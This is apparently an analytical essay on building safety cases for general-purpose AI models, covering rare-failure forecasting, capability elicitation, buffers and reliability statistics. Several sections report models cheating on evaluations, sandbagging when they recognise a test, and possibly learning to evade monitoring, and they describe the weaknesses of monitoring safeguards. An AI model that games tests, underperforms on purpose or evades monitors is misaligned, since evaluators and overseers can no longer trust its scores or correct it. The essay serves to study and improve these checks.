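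They also tested whether some system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

These are good results for a hard problem, but a factor of ten is a wide margin of error in a safety case. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend further, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

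The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Their forecasts therefore account for the number of inputs, but not for adaptive adversaries or new uses.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how testing can miss failures that occur in deployment. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred. If these prompts differ in kind from the rest, the line fitted to the test results provides little information about them.

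Schwarzer and Niekum then applied the method to user prompts labelled "toxic" and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set. The models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and an offensive first word is a mild failure. But the prompts came from real people, whereas Jones and colleagues had used synthetic ones.

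Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model itself so that its rare failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of about three. They warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) finds that existing estimates remain fragile for the rarest failures and that some methods wrongly return a probability of zero.

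Forecasting gives evaluators some grounds for generalising from a test when the deployment resembles it and they have named the behaviour to measure. A developer would not have measured the probability of a behaviour they never thought of.

### Restricting the scope to named applications

Another approach is to limit the inputs and uses that a safety case has to cover. Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each application, based on an ODD adapted to AI. Her version of the ODD has five categories: the application area, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the organisation's assets. The sample list of application areas has seventeen entries, including law, human health and journalism, and she encourages organisations to add their own categories.

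A hospital might use a model only to draft discharge letters, with access limited to staff and a doctor reading every letter. A safety team could list the main harms, such as giving a wrong dose, omitting an allergy or including another patient's details. The narrow scope removes most of the problem of open-ended uses, and the login keeps out most adversaries. There are still far too many possible patient records to test them all. But next month's patients will mostly resemble last month's, so the assumption behind Jones and colleagues' forecasts is much more plausible here than for a public chatbot.

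The public chatbot still has no safety case. Its developer could write one for the hospital tool and another for a legal assistant, but neither would cover what the general public does with the model. Terms of service that list permitted uses would not help unless something enforced them, and software that enforced them by rejecting other requests would itself have to handle any input. No sensor can detect what a user intends to do with an answer in the way that a vehicle can detect rain and slow down or stop.

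Khlaaf argues that evaluators do not need to solve the problem for every conceivable task first. This is sensible advice for an organisation with a particular product in mind, and it may be a reason not to offer a model for open-ended use. But a developer who offers one still has to justify the uses nobody has assessed.

### Arguing from a short list of harms

A developer can also start from harms, because there are far fewer kinds of catastrophe than kinds of request. The cyber inability case works this way. If a model lacks the ability to cause a certain harm, no input will bring that ability out, so a single argument covers all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs, including the untested ones. However, the evidence that the model lacks the ability comes largely from inputs evaluators have tried, so they still have to generalise from those to the rest.

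A safety case also needs the right list of harms. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan sketch a case around two examples: deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They write that it is currently unclear which hazards a frontier AI developer should identify, and they ask who should decide.

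Some earlier proposals count only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. Feakins and his co-authors ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it crosses such a threshold. They also mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which could cause psychological harm without counting as a catastrophe. A safety case that considers only a short list of harms can at best be complete for those harms. That may be enough to make a decision about catastrophic risk, but not to support a general claim that the system is safe.

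For some harms, engineers can control a system's actions instead of having to account for every input. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes every action a program takes and can stop each one. For example, a bank might let an AI agent prepare payments while separate software blocks any transfer to an account not on an approved list. Nothing a user types to the agent can change that, as long as the agent cannot edit the list or bypass the software.

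This guarantee is stronger than anything testing can provide, but it covers only actions that engineers can specify, observe and interrupt. They have to revisit the list of actions whenever somebody gives the agent a new tool. The guarantee does not help when the harm lies in content, such as advice that a person reads or a file that is harmful only because of what it contains. A chatbot only delivers text, so almost all of its possible harms are of this kind. Developers use filters to block harmful content, but some still gets through.

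### Assessing the whole system in its setting

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) object to judging a model apart from the system and organisation in which it works. BIG stands for balanced (weighing safety against other values such as fairness), integrated (joining the technical and social arguments) and grounded (following established safety practice). The safety case has an ethical argument at the top, an argument about the whole system beneath it, and an argument about the AI model beneath that. Like Koopman's approach, this one requires the case to cover departures from the system's defined operating context.

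One example is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suddenly changing the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The system recommended such a change in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. After the developers changed what the system took into account and penalised large dose changes during training, the figure fell to 8 per cent.

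That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, but the developers found the problem without searching every possible patient record, because they knew from medicine which failure to look for. An assessment of the whole system can use such knowledge, as well as safeguards outside the model such as human checks and backup systems. But the paper's examples of tracing a hazard to a requirement or a repair all involve specialised systems. Its main example for a general-purpose model is a government evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not tied to a particular use.

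Feakins, Habli and Morgan extend this approach to the system's whole life in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They object that, in frontier AI safety cases, developers call a system safe because they found no problem at deployment. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because test planes do not crash. Evidence about such decisions would be valuable for general-purpose AI because it could apply to inputs nobody has tested.

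It is less clear how much evidence developers can obtain from the development process. An aircraft engineer can calculate the effect of strengthening a wing, but a developer who removes dangerous material from the training data usually has to test the model to find out the effect, because the design does not determine what the model learns. Some of the evidence from development therefore depends on the same limited tests.

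Habli and colleagues accept that some capabilities of frontier models, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight, are a concern "regardless of the specific context". They therefore keep a separate argument for the general-purpose model and want high confidence that it does not behave in these ways, whatever its eventual use. For this argument they adapt a scheme from *Safety Cases* (2024), which describes sixteen example arguments for advanced AI. None received full marks for practicality, strength and scalability to very powerful systems.

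## Capabilities that testing misses until methods improve

The evidence for the cyber inability case comes largely from elicitation, the use of prompting, tools, extra training and computing power to bring out what a model can do. Evaluators can report that the methods they tried did not produce a dangerous result, but the safety case holds only if this is also true of untried methods, including ones not yet invented.

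### The form of an inability claim

Let *A* be the set of all methods available to anyone who might misuse the model during the period the safety case covers. The inability claim is then:

for every method *m* in *A*, the model fails at the dangerous task when someone uses *m*.

Evaluators can refute the claim that no method will elicit a capability by finding one method that does. If they try fifty methods and all fail, they have ruled out only those fifty and do not know how many others remain. If the safety case covers a year, the claim also covers methods invented during that year, which nobody can list in advance.

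*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the ability itself, as a French dictionary would in a translation test. If such a prompt exists but the developer does not know it, the capability is hidden from the developer. Showing that a model does not possess a capability is therefore hard, because an undiscovered prompt might bring it out. The definition also excludes further training, so people who can retrain the model have methods it does not cover.

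People can justify a claim about every member of a set without listing the members. An engineer can reject all designs for a perpetual-motion machine, including future ones, because they would violate the conservation of energy. No theory of language models yet supports such a claim about all elicitation methods. Evaluators can still be confident that a model lacks an ability when it is far from having it, since no prompt will get a working cyberattack out of a model that cannot write a correct line of code. Their confidence should fall as the model's scores approach the danger threshold.

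### Four routes to later gains

A model can become more capable after its developer has finished training it. People can write better prompts, give it tools such as a web browser or a command line, or add a scaffold, a program that organises its work into steps. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or let it use more computation on each task, either in one long attempt or in many short ones.

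The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) has a checklist for trying elicitation methods systematically. Yet AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and warns that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a prompt that drew the strongest performance from last year's model may not do so for this year's.

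*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such different improvements using a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation *C* reaches a certain score with the improvement, and a model without it would need *C*′ to reach the same score, the gain is *C*′/*C*. In one case, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use tools beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20.

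| Route | Example | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 |
| Tools | Teaching it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 |
| Scaffold | Letting it plan, test its code and learn from failed attempts | More than 10 |
| Further training | Training it on coding puzzles that it wrote and a program checked | More than 22 |
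| More computation per task | Making 1,000 times as many attempts at each coding problem | More than 100 |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reports that most of the improvements it examined, all made after a model's initial training, raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, which meant that many more people could afford to fine-tune a frontier model than to train one.

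The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they drew on may have used benchmarks that favored the new technique. A large gain can also mean that extra training computation hardly helps on a particular benchmark. They calculated one gain of 1,200,000, which they thought implausible. The benchmarks also did not measure dangerous abilities, and many of the gains were narrow. For example, a calculator helps a model with arithmetic but not with breaking into a network.

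Several of these techniques are now standard, so evaluators can include them in their tests from the start. Some gains, such as the one from taking a majority vote among many answers, may be available only once. So although the historical figures show that people repeatedly found large improvements in models after their training had finished, they do not show how much improvement is still to come.

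### More computation per task

Recent evidence about computation is more relevant to the cyber inability case, because it comes from the same kind of test. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may read and write during an attempt. For a long time the limit made little difference, because models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. In March 2026, AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, for which it and the security company Irregular raised the limits on their private cyber tests. They found that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

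At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, which an attacker with a single valuable target could easily spend. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. The expense of further gains therefore grows quickly for evaluators, who have to repeat many tasks several times.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to other fields. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added AISI's existing data from two cyber benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models. Each model made five attempts per task in each condition. Token budgets in the five main benchmarks were between ten and a thousand times the usual ones. When a model's working memory filled up,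 it replaced earlier material with a summary. It could also submit another answer after a failed one. They kept these techniques simple to find out what evaluators could achieve without tailoring the set-up to each test.

Larger compute budgets improved results substantially in cybersecurity, mathematics and several other areas, and newer models generally gained more. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. An attacker's model can often check whether a break-in has worked, so cyber evaluations with limited budgets may understate what it can do.

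The same article estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed one simulated network attack, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

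These results show that a developer could wrongly judge a model to be below a danger threshold by stopping the test too soon. They do not show that the models could carry out the same attacks on defended networks. AISI also told models when they had succeeded in its cyber tests, and it used too few tasks to measure the success rates precisely.

If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. A score that has levelled off is more reassuring, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or poor memory management can also cause a plateau. The plateau may therefore reflect the limits of one test set-up rather than those of the model.

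Barrett and colleagues' checklist for cyber inability cases includes the doubt that evaluators may have designed a test on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability being tested. By late 2025, anyone who had set a small budget because earlier models could not use a large one had made this mistake, probably without noticing.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Models are scored on how many actions they need compared with people. The model plays through a harness, the software that passes it information about the game and controls what it can remember.

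On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published results for the model on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark using two different harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, in which the model kept only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserved its internal reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. The gap was widest when the model had little computation for reasoning. At the "low" setting, it scored 17.5 per cent with the standard harness and 98.0 per cent with the other. The second harness also cost less to run at every setting.

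OpenAI had noticed the same effect in its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also lost its oldest moves as the record grew. Preserving the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

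The puzzles have fixed rules and no connection to hacking or weapons, so neither model's results are evidence of a dangerous capability. The improvement came from two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products, not from an unforeseen invention. Evaluators can remove this particular doubt by testing a model under conditions at least as favourable as those in which its users will run it. ARC Prize had a good reason to use the standard harness, because it wanted to compare models from different companies on equal terms, but a safety case requires a measure of the model's best performance.

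A developer's incentive to elicit a model's full capability depends on how the score will be used. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the 99.9 per cent result, but the lower figure would have been more convenient for an inability case.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it arrived at three very different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated (METR, 2026). It exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

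- If METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If it counted cheating as success, the horizon was over 270 hours.

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work, which means the estimate rules out very little. The interval is so wide because removing the suspect attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement.

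If a model steals the answer to a test task, counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability, because it has not shown that it could do the work. But counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Scoring is harder still for a cyber safety case, because finding and exploiting a bug in the test software is itself a cyber skill, even if the task was supposed to measure something else.

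METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it assumes that the model was not far ahead of the trend, and it relies partly on figures from OpenAI, the company with the most at stake. OpenAI also had a right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

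More than one evaluator has found models cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating in cyber evaluations had attempted it. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Undetected cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, whereas a small token budget can make it look less capable. Evaluators therefore cannot treat every testing error as an underestimate and correct for it by adding a margin.

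### Models that recognise tests or underperform

Tests can miss a capability because the evaluators' methods are inadequate. A negative result is even weaker evidence if the model may also be deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes avoiding further oversight as a common motive for sandbagging. A model that can tell a test from real use could underperform only when tested.

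A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 per cent chance before testing that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model without it always fails the test. If the test misses the ability in 5 per cent of the models that have it, a failure reduces the chance to

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70) ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 per cent. If models that have the ability fail half the time because they recognise the test, the chance after a failure is about 18 per cent. More tests would help if each gave an independent chance of catching the model. But a model that underperforms whenever it recognises a test may fail all of them for the same reason.

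Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities. They trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the lost performance by fine-tuning the models without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. Recovering performance on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge took a few hundred examples. Training on one group of problems also restored good performance on others.

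This is encouraging for evaluators, but it depends on having good examples. When the examples were often wrong, or the model could not imitate them well, performance stayed lower no matter how many examples were used. If a model can do something that no person can, nobody can write a correct example of it. In some experiments, the researchers could reward good answers instead of demonstrating them, but someone must still be able to recognise a good answer. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and the tasks were ordinary coding, mathematics and knowledge questions.

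*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial exercise between two teams. One team prepared two models that underperformed in certain tests and three harmless models with distracting quirks. The second team had to work out which were which. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, it had classified only one of the five correctly, having missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train them, it got two right.

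The training itself worked better than this score suggests. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, which confused the investigators because an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. That confusion matters much less for an inability case. If a model's score crosses the danger threshold after one example, the developer can no longer claim that it lacks the ability, whatever the reason for its earlier score.

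Taylor and colleagues found that training on different tasks did not bring out the abilities that models were hiding. Evaluators would therefore need a correct example of the dangerous task, or of a very similar one. The researchers had trained the underperforming models to follow a rule. A model that had developed its own reasons to hide an ability might be easier to detect, because its reasoning could reveal what it was doing, or harder, because it might resist the training. The experiment used too few models to estimate how often either kind would go undetected.

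These experiments do not show that current frontier models hide dangerous abilities. But METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. This makes deliberate underperformance harder to dismiss, though it does not show that it happened.

Evaluators can make tests of dangerous abilities more like real use, but more realistic tests can also do more damage. In its cyber tests, AISI gives models access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and switches off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. In July 2026, during one such evaluation, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a testing system through the Tor anonymity network.

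### Capability buffers

Since nobody can list future methods, a developer might allow for their total effect with a capability buffer, which is a margin between a model's measured capability and the danger threshold. The developer then claims only that no available combination of methods will improve the model by more than a stated amount, rather than that no method will ever work.

In the example from Buhl and colleagues, the buffer covers a year of better prompts and tools, as well as additional training that uses more than 10 per cent of the original training computation. Exceeding the buffer requires a new safety case and so triggers a review. Davidson and colleagues recommend a buffer for the same reason, which is that any measurement of a dangerous capability is only a lower bound. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded one time in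 ten and reached a danger threshold if it passed half the tasks.

Suppose that a developer estimates that a model would need the equivalent of ten times its training computation to reach the danger threshold. The buffer is then 10x. A few months later, somebody publishes a better scaffold that is worth 5x on the relevant tasks. Somebody else then finds a way of fine-tuning the model that is worth 4x. Either improvement alone would leave the model below the threshold. Together they are worth

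5 × 4 = 20,

which is twice the buffer.

This calculation assumes that the gains multiply, so that fine-tuning helps a model with the new scaffold as much as it helps one without. Davidson and colleagues suspect that improvements to the same task have diminishing returns, but they did not have enough data to be sure. Even if returns do diminish, the scaffold's 5x gain leaves room for only another 2x, and the model crosses the threshold if fine-tuning adds more than that. Some improvements may also reinforce each other. For example, a model might gain little from a complicated tool until it has been trained to use it.

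The starting point can also be wrong. AISI's estimate of the length of cyber task one recent model could complete rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million, without a new scaffold, a new prompt or further training. A developer who measured a buffer from the lower figure would have lost much of it even without new methods. Task length and compute-equivalent gain are different units, so this sixfold increase cannot be used directly in the calculation above, but the error is of the same kind.

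The amount of additional training is also a doubtful measure of how much a model has improved, because the choice of training data can matter more than the length of training. Most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues examined cost far less than 10 per cent as much as the original training, and some of it brought large gains.

Buffers work best when a model is far below the threshold and its developer has already used the strongest known methods. They are least reliable when a small error in the measurement or forecast would change the decision. A very large buffer would be safer, but developers could then rarely make an inability case for a frontier model.

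### Assuming that the capability is present

Another response is to assume that the model has the dangerous capability instead of trying to prove that it doesn't. The safety case then makes no claim of inability that a later discovery about elicitation could overturn. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached Critical cyber capability, the highest level in the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also had some preliminary evidence that the model had reached that level.

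The argument for safety then rested on three safeguards, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes. Security measures limit what the model can reach. Alignment training is meant to make the model less likely to take harmful or unauthorised actions. Monitoring software inspects the model's internal activity at every token it generates and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. If an alert concerns a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

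The monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the models it covered, and many Astra workloads had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure environments. But relying on safeguards makes some doubts less serious. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks DeepMind's scheming inability case, which outside reviewers had criticised, so that it relies mainly on safeguards. It finds that many doubts that would have been fatal to an inability argument alone matter less in the new version, and that there is a strong case for dropping the inability part altogether.

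Other doubts take their place, and OpenAI's three safeguards raise several:

- The monitoring software may not recognise an unfamiliar attack. It uses the model's reasoning where this is available, but AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.
- An hour may be too long. Knight Capital's faulty trading code did its damage in 45 minutes.
- Training a model not to misbehave may teach it to misbehave less visibly. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct partly reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour. It would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, in case that model had learned to evade the monitoring.
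- The isolation may have a gap that the developer does not know about, and a model with Critical cyber capability would be unusually good at finding it.

Developers can investigate these doubts more directly than methods that do not exist yet, by attacking their own monitoring software, timing its alerts and looking for gaps in the isolation. However, such a precaution covers only the capabilities that somebody has thought to assume. It also still requires elicitation. To find out whether the safeguards would stop a highly capable model, testers need that model's best attempt at getting past them. If their prompts are poor, their token budget is too small or the model underperforms on purpose, the safeguards will look stronger than they are.

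## The missing operating history

Testers can only look for problems that somebody has thought of. An operating history, the record of a system's failures and failure-free use in real conditions, can reveal others. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 787, which it had certified, because of battery problems. In 2019 it grounded the 737 Max after two fatal crashes caused by a design fault in MCAS, a system that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

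*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes such groundings as extreme cases of a routine process. Airlines report incidents promptly, investigators look for the causes, and the FAA orders repairs or workarounds for every aircraft of the type. The paper cites a statistical model in which this process makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the process works only within a genuine safety culture. In their view, Boeing did not follow established safety requirements for MCAS, and the FAA's oversight was weak.

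A long record also shows how often engineers' lists of doubts turn out to be incomplete. Suppose a regulator has certified 40 types of aircraft, and two later proved to have a critical fault nobody had listed. The regulator can then be about 95 per cent confident that the next type has no such fault, provided it resembles the earlier ones and any faults in those have had time to appear.

### How much a clean record proves

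Suppose that a system has the same probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The probability of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

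*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run of *n* uses without a failure would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 uses without a failure, the limit is 1 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023) gives 459 as the number of failure-free samples needed for 99 per cent confidence that a system works at least 99 per cent of the time.

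The required numbers become enormous for catastrophes. To show that a system meets the illustrative limit from Buhl and colleagues, a one-in-ten-million annual chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths, a developer who counts each year of deployment as one trial would need

3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million

years without such an event. More users would not shorten the wait. If the service has a billion users, each user's share of the permitted risk is 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The developer then needs 3 × 10¹⁶ user-years of experience, and a billion users take 30 million years to provide them.

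A large number of conversations can be misleading for the same reason. After a billion harmless conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is three in a billion, so the record is compatible with an average of three harmful events in the next billion. At that rate, the chance of no harm in the next billion is 5 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the clean record is not enough to establish this. Three failures would matter a great deal if each one helped somebody start an epidemic, even though three wrong train times would hardly matter.

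### Two classic results about software

Engineers faced this problem long before frontier AI, because some aircraft systems are required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long testing would take to check such a requirement. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testers who ran a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but they could rarely afford more than ten. One failure would also be too few for a reliable estimate.

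Butler and Finelli then asked whether removing bugs would be quicker. They took six programs from an earlier experiment, in which the failure rate had fallen fairly regularly as programmers fixed bugs, and assumed the trend would continue. They calculated how long it would take to find just the last bug before each program reached one failure in a billion hours. Even for a slow system that handled one input a minute, with tests running a thousand times faster than normal operation, it would take 19 to 66 years.

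Redundancy might seem to solve the problem. Suppose that three teams write separate versions of a program, that each version fails once in a million runs, and that the system adopts the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail together in about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

of all runs. At one run a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in a hundred million. Without independence, Butler and Finelli show that it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 per cent. To establish independence by experiment, testers would have to measure joint failures as rare as the system failures they hoped to rule out. A developer who uses one AI model to check another has the same difficulty, and models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

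Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why debugging brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, total test time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

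Better statistics would not remove this limit, because the failures provide too little information. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software, even by combining several kinds of evidence. Such a system may still be dependable enough, but nobody can demonstrate it. They thought engineers could often make accurate predictions when the requirements were more modest.

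### A service with a billion users

Operating experience now accumulates much faster than it did in the early 1990s. A service with a billion users who each spend an hour a week on it would take ten weeks to reach 10¹⁰ hours, the figure that made Butler and Finelli's test impractical.

This helps developers find frequent, visible failures. If those users hold ten billion conversations a week, a fault that affects one conversation in a million will appear about 10,000 times in the first week. People will complain and post screenshots, and the developer will learn of problems that nobody had listed.

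But a larger service also has more opportunities to fail. If it has run for ten weeks without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the rate is three catastrophes per ten weeks, or about 16 a year. A small aviation fleet with the same ten-week record would have the same yearly limit. The large service's record supports a much lower limit per hour of use, but the public is exposed to all the hours together.

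The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a share *d* of them, a clean record limits *dp* instead of *p*, and the upper limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*dn*).

Suppose that one harmful answer in a thousand is reported. A billion conversations without a reported harm are then compatible with 3,000 harmful answers in the next billion. A patient may never learn that a chatbot's advice made an illness worse, and a criminal who got useful help has good reason not to report it. Other harms take time to appear. If a model puts a security flaw into a program, attackers may not exploit it for a year, and until then the conversation looks like a success.

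The conversations are also not independent trials with a fixed failure rate. Ten thousand students asking about the same exam question provide little more evidence than one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers could not use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another. New uses and new attacks keep changing a general-purpose model's environment. Once somebody publishes a prompt that defeats its safeguards, thousands of people can copy it the same day. Last month's failure rate is then a poor guide to next month's, and the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues has the same weakness.

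### Adding prior confidence to experience

Regulators have nonetheless certified aircraft that proved extremely safe, without waiting for a million years of operation. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this success by combining experience with prior confidence that the system contains no critical fault.

Let *c* be the probability, before the system enters service, that it has no fault that could cause a critical failure. If it does have one, let *q* be the chance that it fails on any one use. A system without such a fault never fails critically, so the probability of *n* uses without a critical failure is

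*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first stays the same. If *c* is 0.9, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that no critical failure will occur, however long the system is in use. Bloomfield and Rushby think this fits the basic aim of the aviation rules, that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure during the whole operating life of an aircraft type.

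However, if a regulator certifies ten types with 90 per cent confidence in each, one of them will probably have a fault. Failure-free use can then provide further reassurance. To calculate how much, engineers would normally have to estimate how likely each value of *q* is, and they seldom have good grounds for doing so. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by assuming the worst case. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have appeared already, and one that causes them extremely rarely may never appear. The worst case is a fault between these extremes, which causes failures rarely enough to have escaped notice but often enough to cause one later.

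The result is simple for a future period as long as the past one. Let *y* be the probability that a system with a fault would have survived the past period. Given that no failure occurred, the probability of an equally long period without failure is

(*c* + (1 − *c*)*y*²) / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*y*).

The lowest value this can take, whatever *y* is, is

2√*c* / (1 + √*c*).

| Prior confidence that there is no critical fault | Worst-case chance of an equally long period without failure |
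|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 0% | 0% |

Operating experience strengthens existing confidence in a system, but it guarantees nothing by itself. Under the worst-case assumption, a system that certainly has a fault may have survived by luck and may fail on its next use.

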